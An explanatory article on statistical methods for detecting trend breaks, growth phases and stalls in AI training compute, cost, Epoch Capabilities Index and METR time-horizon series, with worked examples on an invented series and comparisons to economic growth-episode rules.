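# Identifying sustained growth and stagnation phases in AI capability and compute trends

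## What do the series measure, and what would a growth phase or a stall look like?

Researchers track AI progress with a handful of time series. Each point is one AI model, plotted by release date against the computation used to train it, the cost of that training, or its score on a test. Analysts fit lines to the points to find out whether progress is steady, speeding up or stalling. One of these charts comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, described it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, who search it for signs that the boom is tapering off or accelerating.

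Analysts have drawn quite different conclusions from largely the same few dozen models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows the capabilities of the best models rising along a straight line since September 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, interpreted METR's data as showing that growth had jumped from about 3× a year before 2024 to about 10×, and expected it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought it impossible to say whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. Choosing between these interpretations requires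 knowing what the data points represent and what shapes the trend could take.

### Inputs, outputs and the log scale

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training cost is the estimated price of the run in dollars. Both measure inputs. Capability, the output, is harder to measure. The simplest output series is the score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that every model attempts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

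Compute, cost and the time horizon grow by multiplication, so analysts plot their logarithms. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and the largest run of each later year is five times bigger: 5 × 10²⁴, then 2.5 × 10²⁵, then 1.25 × 10²⁶. On an ordinary axis the early years shrink to nothing beside the last. The base-10 logarithms are 24, 24.7, 25.4 and 26.1, which form a straight line. Its slope, 0.7 a year, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For a growth factor of g per year,

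slope = log₁₀(g), and doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(g).

With g = 5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives these figures for the training compute of leading language models since 2020. It estimates that training cost grows 3.5× a year, which is 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling every 6.6 months. Compute can grow faster than cost because computation gets cheaper. By Epoch's figures, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is roughly the gap between the growth rates of compute and cost.

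Growth factor, slope and doubling time all describe the same line, but comparing growth factors can mislead. When growth rises from 3× to 10× a year, the slope rises from 0.48 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, so the line becomes about 2.1 times as steep even though the growth factor more than triples. Statements about acceleration normally refer to the ratio of the slope after a change to the slope before it.

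### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling. A bad model and a terrible one both score near 0%, a good model and an excellent one both near 100%, and the score only separates models that fall in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the ECI to get round this. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

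score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's slope α sets how steeply scores rise with capability around that point, and is unrelated to the slope of a trend over time.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The best models currently gain 14 points a year, so at that pace the increase takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Even when capability rises in a straight line, then, scores on each benchmark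 rise slowly, speed up and level off, and on a steep benchmark all of this happens within a year or two.

To estimate the three quantities, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them took some of the older benchmarks and some of the newer ones, and these overlaps allow the fit to put everything on one scale. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that scores rise steadily over time. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives each model a range of plausible values, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

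The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and halving them all while doubling every slope α leaves α(C − D) unchanged. The equation predicts the same scores either way, so someone has to choose a zero point and a unit. Epoch does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 is therefore meaningful only relative to other models, and the number in "14 points a year" is just as arbitrary. The slope ratio does not depend on these choices, because a different pair of reference values would multiply the trend's slopes before and after a break by the same factor, which cancels.

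Analysts do not take the logarithm of the ECI, first because its zero is arbitrary. If Epoch had set its reference models at 30 and 50, a straight ECI trend would still be straight, but its logarithm would bend far more than it does now. Second, the index already behaves like a logarithm and has no ceiling. Its equation can be rearranged as log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D), so each extra point of C multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor.

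Ho and colleagues found support for this in other data. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. It also tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85. The fitted line gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, close to METR's own estimates. When the index came out, Epoch AI estimated that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A straight line in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in compute. Epoch claims only "in theory" that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability.

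### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person between about a second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them in over 800 timed sessions. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful human times for the rest. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

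For each model they fitted a curve of the same S-shape as in the ECI:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve yields the horizon for 80% success, which came out four to six times shorter. The main difference from the ECI is where difficulty comes from. The ECI infers it from the models' own scores, while METR takes it from human working time, which gives the horizon a unit that anyone can understand. (It does not guarantee an even scale: Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.)

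Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend with a second fit, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. Across 12 leading models, from GPT-2 with a horizon of 2 seconds to o3 with 110 minutes, they found a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days), or growth of about 3.4× a year. They noted that the pace may have picked up in 2024.

### Frontier series and the shapes to tell apart

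Companies release many small or cheap models that aren't meant to be the best. Analysts usually keep these from blurring the trend by fitting a frontier series, which includes only models that set a record or ranked near the top when released. Epoch's compute trend uses the top five models at any time, while Ho and colleagues kept only models that set a new capability record.

In the table, y is the logarithm of the series at time t for compute, cost and the horizon, and the plain value for the ECI. The symbol τ is the date of a break, if there is one.

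| Shape | Formula | Example: training compute that had been growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady line | y = a + bt | It goes on growing 5× a year |
| Slope change | slope b before τ, a different slope after | From τ on it grows 2.5× a year |
| Level shift | y = a + bt, plus a constant from τ on | One run is ten times bigger than the trend implied; growth of 5× a year resumes from there |
| Stall | slope near zero, or far below b, for at least a stated minimum time | The largest runs stay about the same size for that long |
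| Smooth curvature | y = a + bt + ct², or an S-curve | Growth is 5× one year, 4.5× the next, then 4× |

A sustained growth phase is a stretch in which the trend line keeps a steady slope for at least a minimum length of time, stated in advance. Even after the slope falls on a log scale, growth can be very fast by the standards of other industries. On Epoch's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The slope roughly halved, but the computing power sold still doubles about every nine months. In the dashboard's figures for chip performance per dollar, there was almost no improvement until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips took over the market. Epoch summarises the whole period as growth of 49% a year, which is a fair average of a flat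 stretch and a jump.

Some of these shapes are hard to tell apart at first. If an ECI frontier is rising 14 points a year, a one-off jump of 7 points and a doubling of the slope both put it at the same height six months later. After a year, the doubled slope puts it 7 points higher than the jump does. The argument over Anthropic's recent models is about which of these two changes happened. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump at the model Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He argued that once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, only a steeper line fit. A gradual bend is also hard to distinguish from a sharp corner when few data points lie near it. Ho and colleagues conceded that their search for accelerations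 assumed a single sharp corner, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

### Why the data are awkward

The series contain few data points. METR based its original trend on twelve models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes METR's revised task suite, re-estimates only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the old ones. The ECI covers a short period. A reader noted in a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it left out models from before 2023.

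The dates are irregular too. Developers release models on their own schedules, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the group may measure a model late or skip it. A gap in the chart can therefore reflect a lull in progress or models that METR has not measured.

All the values are estimates, some of them very rough. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI attaches a confidence grade, based on 90% intervals, to the figures in its database of models. In the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o3 has an ECI of 146.8 with an interval from 143.9 to 148.9, a width equal to about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Time horizon estimates are much less certain for the longest horizons. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the interval that Lee quotes runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest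 tasks in the suite and few were left that could show its upper limit. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of growth even if the horizon doubles every four months. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though METR's own account of that update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), still has "getting harder to measure" in its title.

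The errors are also not independent. Every model in METR's chart faces the same tasks, so an unusually easy batch raises all the horizons. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any particular model. Epoch refits all the models in the ECI jointly whenever new scores arrive, so an old model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Refitting can also move an estimated break in the trend.

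A series made only of records can never fall. A model that doesn't set a record is left out, so a stall adds no points, and a line through the existing ones stays as steep as it was. The evidence of a stall is the time since the last record. GPT-4 had what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a "record run" at the top of the ECI, and growth resumed afterward. Measurement error makes these waits harder to interpret, because a model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to enter the series, and later models must then beat that inflated score to count as records.

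## How is a break in a trend found?

Most methods for finding a break fit the same points twice, once with a single straight line and once with separate lines before and after some date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more freedom to follow the points, including the noise. The methods therefore test whether the fit improved by more than noise alone would explain.

Take an invented series of eight half-yearly values, in base-2 logarithms so that one unit is one doubling:

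0.2, 0.8, 2.2, 2.8, 5.2, 6.8, 9.2, 10.8

The usual measure of misfit is the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared vertical distances from each point to the line. The best single line has an RSS of 3.08. Two separate lines, one through the first four points and one through the last four, have a combined RSS of 0.256. Their slopes are 0.92 and 1.92 doublings per half-year, a ratio of 2.1, so the doubling time falls from 6.5 months to 3.1 months.

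### A date fixed beforehand

The oldest of the standard tests, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, applies when the analyst knows where the break should be before looking at the series. In the form given by Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, it is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2k)],

where RSS₁ belongs to the single line, RSS₂ to the two lines together, n is the number of points and k the number of parameters per line (here two, a level and a slope). The numerator is the improvement per extra parameter. The denominator estimates the noise from what the two lines still fail to explain. For the invented series,

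F = [(3.08 − 0.256) / 2] / [0.256 / 4] ≈ 22.

The degrees of freedom in this calculation are 2, the number of extra parameters in the two-line fit, and 4, the number of data points minus that fit's four parameters. If the true trend were straight and the errors independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 6.94 in only 5% of such series. With these degrees of freedom, the exact probability of getting at least a given F by chance is (1 + F/2)⁻². For F = 22 this is 0.7%, well below 5%, so the test rejects the single line.

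All of this depends on choosing the date for reasons outside the series. An analyst could justify September 2024, for example, because OpenAI released o1-preview that month, the first reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). But an analyst who notices that a chart bends in 2024 and then looks for an event to explain it has searched for the date, even if they run only one test.

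A high F at a chosen date also doesn't show that the break is there. Zivot simulated 200 points whose slope tripled after the 100th. The Chow test gave an F of 374 at the true date, but it also gave 11 at the 50th point and 18 at the 150th, both far above the threshold. An analyst who tested only one of those two points would have got a significant result 50 points away from the real break.

### Searching over all the dates

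When the break date is unknown, a natural approach is to run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F statistic. The invented series has five candidate dates if each side of the break must have at least two points.

| Last point of the first line | RSS of the two lines | F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.924 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 0.256 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 1.019 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.351 | 2.6 |

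The largest value is the sup-F statistic ("sup" for supremum), also known as the Quandt likelihood ratio:

sup-F = max F(τ), over all candidate dates τ.

The date with the largest F-statistic also minimises the residual sum of squares (RSS). Every series has a largest F, so the scan returns a date even when the series has no break. In a series that Zivot simulated without a break, the scan returned the 142nd of 200 points, with an F of 2.87.

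The threshold has to rise as more dates are searched because noise can produce a large F at any of them. The standard thresholds come from Donald Andrews, who worked out how the largest F behaves in long series without a break. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recomputed his original table with 100,000 simulations per value. Converted to the scale of F, his 5% threshold for a two-parameter line is 2.99 if only the midpoint of the series is tested. It is 4.57 if the search covers the middle fifth, 5.86 if it leaves out 15% of the points at each end, and 6.40 if it leaves out 5% at each end. The threshold rises more slowly as the search widens because neighbouring dates share nearly all of their data, so their F values rise and fall together.

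These numbers apply only to a long series. With eight points, the threshold for a single fixed date is 6.94, higher than Andrews' value for the full search, so comparing 22 with 5.86 would be a mistake. A cruder calculation works for a series of any length. If noise has a 0.7% chance of producing an F of 22 at one given date, its chance of doing so at one or more of five dates is at most five times that, or 3.5%. The break in the invented series is therefore still significant at the 5% level after allowing for the search, but by a much smaller margin. If the analyst had searched two such series and reported only the one that broke, the bound would be 6.9%, too high to pass at that level.

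When nothing is known about the date of a break, Andrews recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the data from the search. Zivot explains that breaks near the ends are hard to identify. In a series of 40 models, this excludes a break among the newest six, which is awkward for AI because the argument is usually about the last few models. An analyst can trim less, but the test then needs a higher threshold, and a break near the end leaves only two or three points for fitting the second line.

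The date of the break is also less certain than the scan suggests. F is 22.0 when the first line ends at the fourth point and 18.6 when it ends at the third, so the data hardly distinguish the two. In *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026) gave every date its own step variable and let a Bayesian procedure choose which steps to keep. Steps at neighbouring dates are almost identical, and for a break of a given size the exact date can't be recovered, but their method can find a window that contains it. According to Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, the most common kind of confidence interval for a break date is too narrow when the break is small, while a more reliable alternative sometimes covers the entire sample.

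### Several breaks

A trend can change more than once. Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the scan to any number of breaks m. For a trend line, the model is

y = aⱼ + bⱼt + error, in segment j,

and the estimated dates are those that make the total RSS over all m + 1 segments as small as possible. Trying every combination soon becomes slow. With 40 points there are 9,139 ways to place three breaks. But these combinations reuse the same segments, of which there are only 40 × 41 / 2 = 820. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, described an algorithm that fits each segment once and then builds up the answer:

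best RSS for the first t points in j segments = min over s of [best RSS for the first s points in j − 1 segments + RSS of one line through points s + 1 to t].

The result is the true minimum, found without trying all the combinations.

The harder problem is choosing m, because each added break lowers the RSS. Three breaks would divide the invented series into four pairs of points, and a line passes exactly through any pair. The RSS would be zero, with nothing left over from which to estimate the noise. Bai and Perron's method therefore needs a minimum segment length, and a test that charges for every break. The statistic for m breaks against none is

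Fₘ = [(RSS₀ − RSSₘ) / 2m] / [RSSₘ / (n − 2(m + 1))],

again at the best dates and with its own critical values. Casini and Perron advise testing first for any breaks at all, up to some maximum such as five, and only then asking whether two fit better than one, three better than two, and so on. Starting with the test for a single break can fail when the trend changes and later changes back. If compute growth slowed for two years and then returned to its old rate, one break anywhere would describe the series badly, and a single-break test could miss both changes.

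A shortcut is to find the strongest break, hold it fixed, and then look for the next. Casini and Perron report that this works in many settings, but that later research found it unreliable for breaks in a linear trend, which is the case that matters for AI series.

### A kink or a jump?

The two lines so far have been free to part company. In the invented series the first line, extended halfway to the fifth point, reaches 3.34, while the second line, extended back to the same place, is at 4.16. The fit contains an upward jump of 0.82 as well as a slope change. An analyst who believes that progress can speed up but can't leap may prefer a segmented fit that keeps the line unbroken:

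continuous kink: y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ)

kink with a jump: the same, plus d for every point after τ.

Here b is the old slope, c the change in slope and d the size of the jump. Standard Bai–Perron software fits only the second kind. According to the manual from the software company Estima, the method can't handle a trend whose slope changes while its level doesn't.

The choice affects the date. Suppose that the series jumps upward and also steepens at τ. The old line and the new line then don't meet at τ but earlier, at

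τ − d/c,

because the new line has to be followed backward until it has lost the height of the jump. A continuous kink has to join the two slopes somewhere, and the crossing point pulls the corner toward it. In the invented series the lines cross at step 3.68, before the fourth point, even though the fourth point lies on the slower line. Least squares compromises and puts the corner exactly at the fourth point, half a step (three months) before the middle of the gap in which the separate lines change over.

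A bigger jump moves the kink even earlier. If we add 1 to each of the last four values, the slopes and the true date of the change stay the same. A fit with two separate lines still places the change between the fourth and fifth points, but the best continuous fit now puts the kink at step 3.76, about four and a half months early. A downward jump makes the kink late. In a real series, a single model that jumps above the trend at the start of a faster period could make the acceleration appear to begin before that model came out.

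Allowing for a jump can also move the estimated date away from the true one. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, simulated series whose slope changed with no jump, then estimated the date using an equation with terms for both. The estimates clustered on either side of the true date, with fewer at the date itself, because the jump term was fitting noise. An analyst can fit the equation with and without the jump term and report both dates. If they differ by several months, the series isn't enough to determine which is right.

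### Choosing by BIC, with curves in the comparison

F tests compare a simpler model with a more elaborate one that contains it. To compare models of different kinds, analysts often use the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, give it as

BIC = −2 log L + p log n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and p the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better. With normal errors, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every model, it becomes

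BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n.

The single line has a BIC of 8 ln(3.08/8) + 2 ln 8 = −3.5. Two lines with the break date fixed beforehand have a BIC of 8 ln(0.256/8) + 4 ln 8 = −19.2. If the analyst searched for the date, it counts as a fifth estimated parameter, which raises the BIC to −17.1. The two-line model is still better, with a BIC 13.7 lower than the single line's.

That comparison leaves out the gradual bend, which two straight lines can imitate quite well. Three simple curves are worth fitting beside any break:

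- quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², in which the slope of the log series rises by the same amount every year;
- exponential, y = a + b·eᶜᵗ, in which the slope rises by the same percentage every year;
- hyperbolic, y = a − b ln(t* − t), in which the slope goes to infinity at a finite date t*.

Since y is a logarithm, all three describe faster-than-exponential growth when b and c are positive. Their fits to the invented series are as follows.

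| Model | Parameters | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 3.08 | −3.5 |
| Hyperbolic curve | 3 | 1.00 | −10.4 |
| Exponential curve | 3 | 0.84 | −11.8 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 0.70 | −13.3 |
| Two separate lines, date searched for | 5 | 0.256 | −17.1 |
| Continuous kink, date searched for | 4 | 0.303 | −17.9 |

The quadratic, which has no break, already improves on the straight line by 9.8, so most of the apparent evidence for a break shows only that the trend isn't straight. The evidence for a sharp change is the remaining gap of about 4 between the quadratic and the models with a break. The kink and jump models differ by 0.7, which is almost no evidence for choosing one over the other.

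Even 4 is less than it seems, because the penalty in BIC comes from a large-sample approximation. On eight points, two lines with a searched break date have a lower BIC than one line whenever F exceeds about 2.4, far below the Chow test's threshold of 6.94 for a date chosen in advance. BIC is lenient toward breaks with so few points, so it can rank the candidates, but a low value isn't a substitute for a test.

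These models all pass close to the same eight invented points, but their forecasts differ a lot. Two years after the last point, the steeper of the two lines has reached 18.6 and the quadratic 22.6, a difference of 4.1 doublings, or a factor of about 17. The hyperbola becomes infinite about five months later.

A slope can also drift irregularly. One of Zivot's simulated series has a slope that takes a small random step at every point and never changes abruptly. The scan still found a maximum F of 113 and dated the "break" to the 77th point. A large maximum F is strong evidence that one straight line is wrong, but only comparing other shapes can suggest what should replace it.

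### Monitoring a series as it grows

The methods described so far analyze a finished series, using the points on both sides of a candidate date. Someone who wants to know this month whether the trend has changed needs a method that updates with every new point.

One such method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the version that Zivot describes, the analyst fits a line to the points so far, forecasts the next one, and records the forecast error. Each error is divided by a factor √fₜ for the uncertainty of that forecast, which is large when the line rests on few points, and the results are added up:

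CUSUMₜ = (1/σ) · Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = (yⱼ − forecast) / √fⱼ

and σ is the typical size of the w's. While the trend holds, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. After a change they share a sign and the total drifts away from zero.

On the invented series the first possible forecast is for the third point. The errors are +0.8 and −0.3 for the third and fourth points, then +1.4, +1.0, +1.5 and +0.9. The running total of the w's, before division by σ, goes 0.3, 0.2, 1.1, 1.7, 2.8, 3.5. It climbs from the fifth point onward, but that point could have been a fluke, and it takes the sixth or seventh to make a pattern. A common alarm version,

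Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ − κ),

subtracts a small allowance κ at every step, never lets the total fall below zero, and sounds when S passes a preset limit. A low limit catches changes sooner and raises more false alarms.

Zivot warns that CUSUM mainly picks up changes in level and that more powerful tests exist. Grantham and colleagues use the same name for a look-back test, which takes the sum of the first k values and subtracts k/n times the total of all n values. This test is meant for level shifts in a series without a trend. On a rising AI series, it would indicate a break simply because the values rise, unless the analyst removed the trend first.

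Bayesian online detection, which Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, introduced in its exact form, produces a probability instead of an alarm. It keeps track of the run length r, the number of points since the last break, and holds a probability for every possible value. When a new point arrives, each run length either grows by one or drops to zero:

P(r grows) ∝ P(r) · π · (1 − H)

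P(r drops to zero) ∝ Σ P(r) · π · H.

Here π is the predicted probability of the new value under a trend with that run length, and H, the hazard, is the preset chance of a break at any step. The last step is to rescale the results so they add up to 1, and the update for the next point starts from these rescaled values.

Suppose that H, the chance of a break at each step, is 1/8, so breaks come every four years on average in a half-yearly series. Suppose also that the analyst was sure until now that the old trend still held. A new value arrives that is 20 times as likely under a fresh trend as under the old one. The odds that a break came just before it are (1/8 × 20) to (7/8 × 1), or 20 to 7, which is a probability of 74%. With H at 1/40, the same value would give 34%. On a short series, the result therefore depends heavily on H, which the analyst chose before seeing any data.

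A new trend also has an unknown level and slope, so its predictions cover a wide range and no single value is very likely. Detecting a real break therefore usually takes several points. Adams and MacKay's examples had more than enough. One had 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, with breaks expected every 250 points. A frontier series in AI may have a dozen points in total. Their basic model also assumes that the values within a run are scattered around a constant and that the parameters after a break are unrelated to those before it. A user with a rising series has to replace the constant with a trend line, and may doubt that a new growth rate is unrelated to the old one.

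### Where the textbook assumptions fail

All the thresholds above rest on assumptions that AI series violate, and the first problem is that the series are short. The F test is exact for eight points only if the errors are normal, which eight points are too few to check. Andrews' table assumes a long series. It also assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, as Casini and Perron point out in their review of later work. In a trend, the explanatory variable is the date, which always increases, so Andrews' values are approximate for trend lines even when there are many points.

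Simulation solves part of this problem. The analyst generates thousands of series with no break, using the real release dates and a realistic amount of noise, and runs the complete search on each. The threshold is the value that the largest F exceeds in 5% of these series. If the analyst also tried several benchmarks or starting years in the original analysis, the simulation must include them too.

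Correlated errors are harder to deal with. Successive models can share an architecture or a developer as well as the test tasks, so when one lies above the trend, the next often does too. The simplest description is

uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + ηₜ,

where u is the distance from the trend, η is new noise and φ says how much of the last deviation persists. With φ at 0.5, a long run of points tells an analyst about as much about its average level as a third as many independent ones. Deviations also wander in stretches, and a stretch above the line at the end of a series looks like an acceleration.

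Climate researchers have had this argument over a much longer record. Grantham and colleagues describe an apparent surge in global warming. In a fit that ignores correlation, the rate rises from about 0.015 °C a year before 2015 to 0.021 °C after. Once the model includes the correlation between yearly temperatures (φ is about 0.53), the surge is no longer statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. But correlation doesn't always account for an apparent break. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the Central England temperature record, compared models with breaks to models with correlated errors and selected one with independent errors and a change to faster warming in the late 1980s. Correlation and breaks can produce similar-looking data, and telling them apart requires a long series on both sides of the change. If φ is 1, every deviation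 is permanent. Harvey and Leybourne's theory implies that the analyst should then look for the break in the changes from one point to the next, because a fit to the values themselves can't reliably locate a jump. A frontier series may well behave this way, since each record-setting model tends to build on the one before.

The last problem is that record-setting scores are partly luck. Least squares assumes that errors average zero, but the errors of record-setters tend to be positive. If two equally capable models take a noisy test, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations of the noise above their true level. With ten models, the figure is 1.54. If the number of serious contenders per half-year grew from two to ten, the frontier would therefore rise by about one standard deviation even if the models were no more capable. A quick increase in contenders would look like a level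 shift, and a gradual one would look like a period of faster growth. A simulation that adds noise to a fixed list of record-setters misses this effect. To capture it, the simulation has to include all the models and pick out the records again in each run.

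## When does a phase count as sustained growth or as a stall?

A break date marks where a trend changed, but the new trend may last months or years. Economists face the same problem with national incomes, for which they have decades of data from more than a hundred countries. They have therefore written explicit rules for how fast and how long an economy must grow before the growth counts as an episode.

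### Rules from economics

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, counted an acceleration as starting in year t if it met three conditions:

- income per person grew at least 3.5% a year from t to t + 7;
- that rate was at least 2 percentage points higher than the rate from t − 7 to t;
- income in year t + 7 was at least as high as in any year up to t.

The minimum rate excludes a country whose economy has only stopped shrinking. The minimum rise excludes one that was already growing fast, and the new peak excludes one that is only recovering from a war or a crash. Measuring growth over eight years excludes short booms. If several neighbouring years qualified, the economists chose the one with the largest F-statistic, as in the scan for an unknown break date.

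Hausmann and colleagues found 83 growth accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. The count depends heavily on the minimum length, rising to 125 with five-year windows and falling to 37 with ten-year windows. Changing the minimum growth rate matters less, giving 90 episodes at 3% and 68 at 4%. They called their thresholds "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary".

The choice of data also affects which episodes appear and when they start. Of the 56 episodes that could be checked against a second set of income figures, 46 appeared there as well, but six of those had start dates more than two years apart. After 1990, Haiti grew 12.7% a year in one dataset and shrank 5% a year in the other.

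Growth that lasts eight years can still slow afterwards. Of the 69 accelerations that the economists could follow for longer, 37 were followed by growth of at least 2% a year over roughly the next decade. The other 32 were followed by slower growth or contraction.

The filter also can't detect steady growth. De Haan et al. (2024) point out that it finds no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, despite the country's impressive growth, because the growth rate never rose by two percentage points over eight years. For the same reason, the filter would miss an AI trend that grew at a constant high rate for a decade.

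Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2008), in *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, defined a whole spell of growth instead of only its beginning. They estimated breaks in the growth of 140 countries with a variant of Bai and Perron's method. A growth spell begins with an upward break followed by average growth of at least 2% a year, and ends with a downward break followed by average growth below 2%. A slowdown from 9% to 5% therefore doesn't end a spell, and an improvement from −6% to −1% doesn't start one. If a spell is still running when the data end, they record it as incomplete because its full length is unknown. Any current growth phase in AI would be incomplete too.

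They also had to choose a minimum distance between breaks. They found 290 breaks with a five-year minimum and 171 with an eight-year minimum. A long minimum misses real changes that are close together or near the ends of the data. A short one picks up business cycles and commodity booms, and it may require testing for a break in as few as 11 observations, where the test is unreliable. With the eight-year minimum, the smallest sample they would test has 17 observations, the same as the number of record-setting models Epoch AI had for its entire analysis of whether ECI growth had sped up.

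Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan's 1971 procedure for dating business cycles identifies peaks and troughs instead of changes in slope. In monthly data, peaks and troughs must alternate, a rise or fall must last at least five months, and a full cycle must last at least fifteen. The procedure discards any turning point within six months of either end of the series, because a few more months of data could easily overturn it. A frontier series never falls, so it has no peaks or troughs to identify, and an analyst would have to apply these rules to its growth rate or to its distance from a long-run trend.

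### How common are plateaus in AI benchmarks?

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from the public archive Papers With Code, with data up to mid-2021. They traced the best result on each benchmark over time and kept only the curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which were 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. They rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, gave all of them the same length, and grouped them by shape with a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that places similar curves near each other.

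| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a breakthrough | 241 | 22% |

Plateaus were therefore common, and so were plateaus that ended in a jump. But the shapes can't be compared with a growth threshold, because rescaling removes the size of the gain and the time it took. The shapes also depend on when the data stop. A curve in the breakthrough group had only small gains before its jump. If the data had stopped then, rescaling those gains to run from 0 to 1 could have put the curve in either of the other groups.

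A flat curve can also have several causes. Ott and colleagues distinguish between a lack of technical progress, a loss of interest among researchers, and a benchmark whose ceiling leaves no room for improvement. Missing data are another possible cause, since Ott and colleagues estimated that the archive contained only about a third of all record-setting results.

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied how long records last in nine datasets. One covered 385 AI tasks from the same archive, with 10,439 algorithms, and the other eight included superconductors, Formula 1 lap times and programming contests. In all nine, records came in bursts separated by long pauses. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be.

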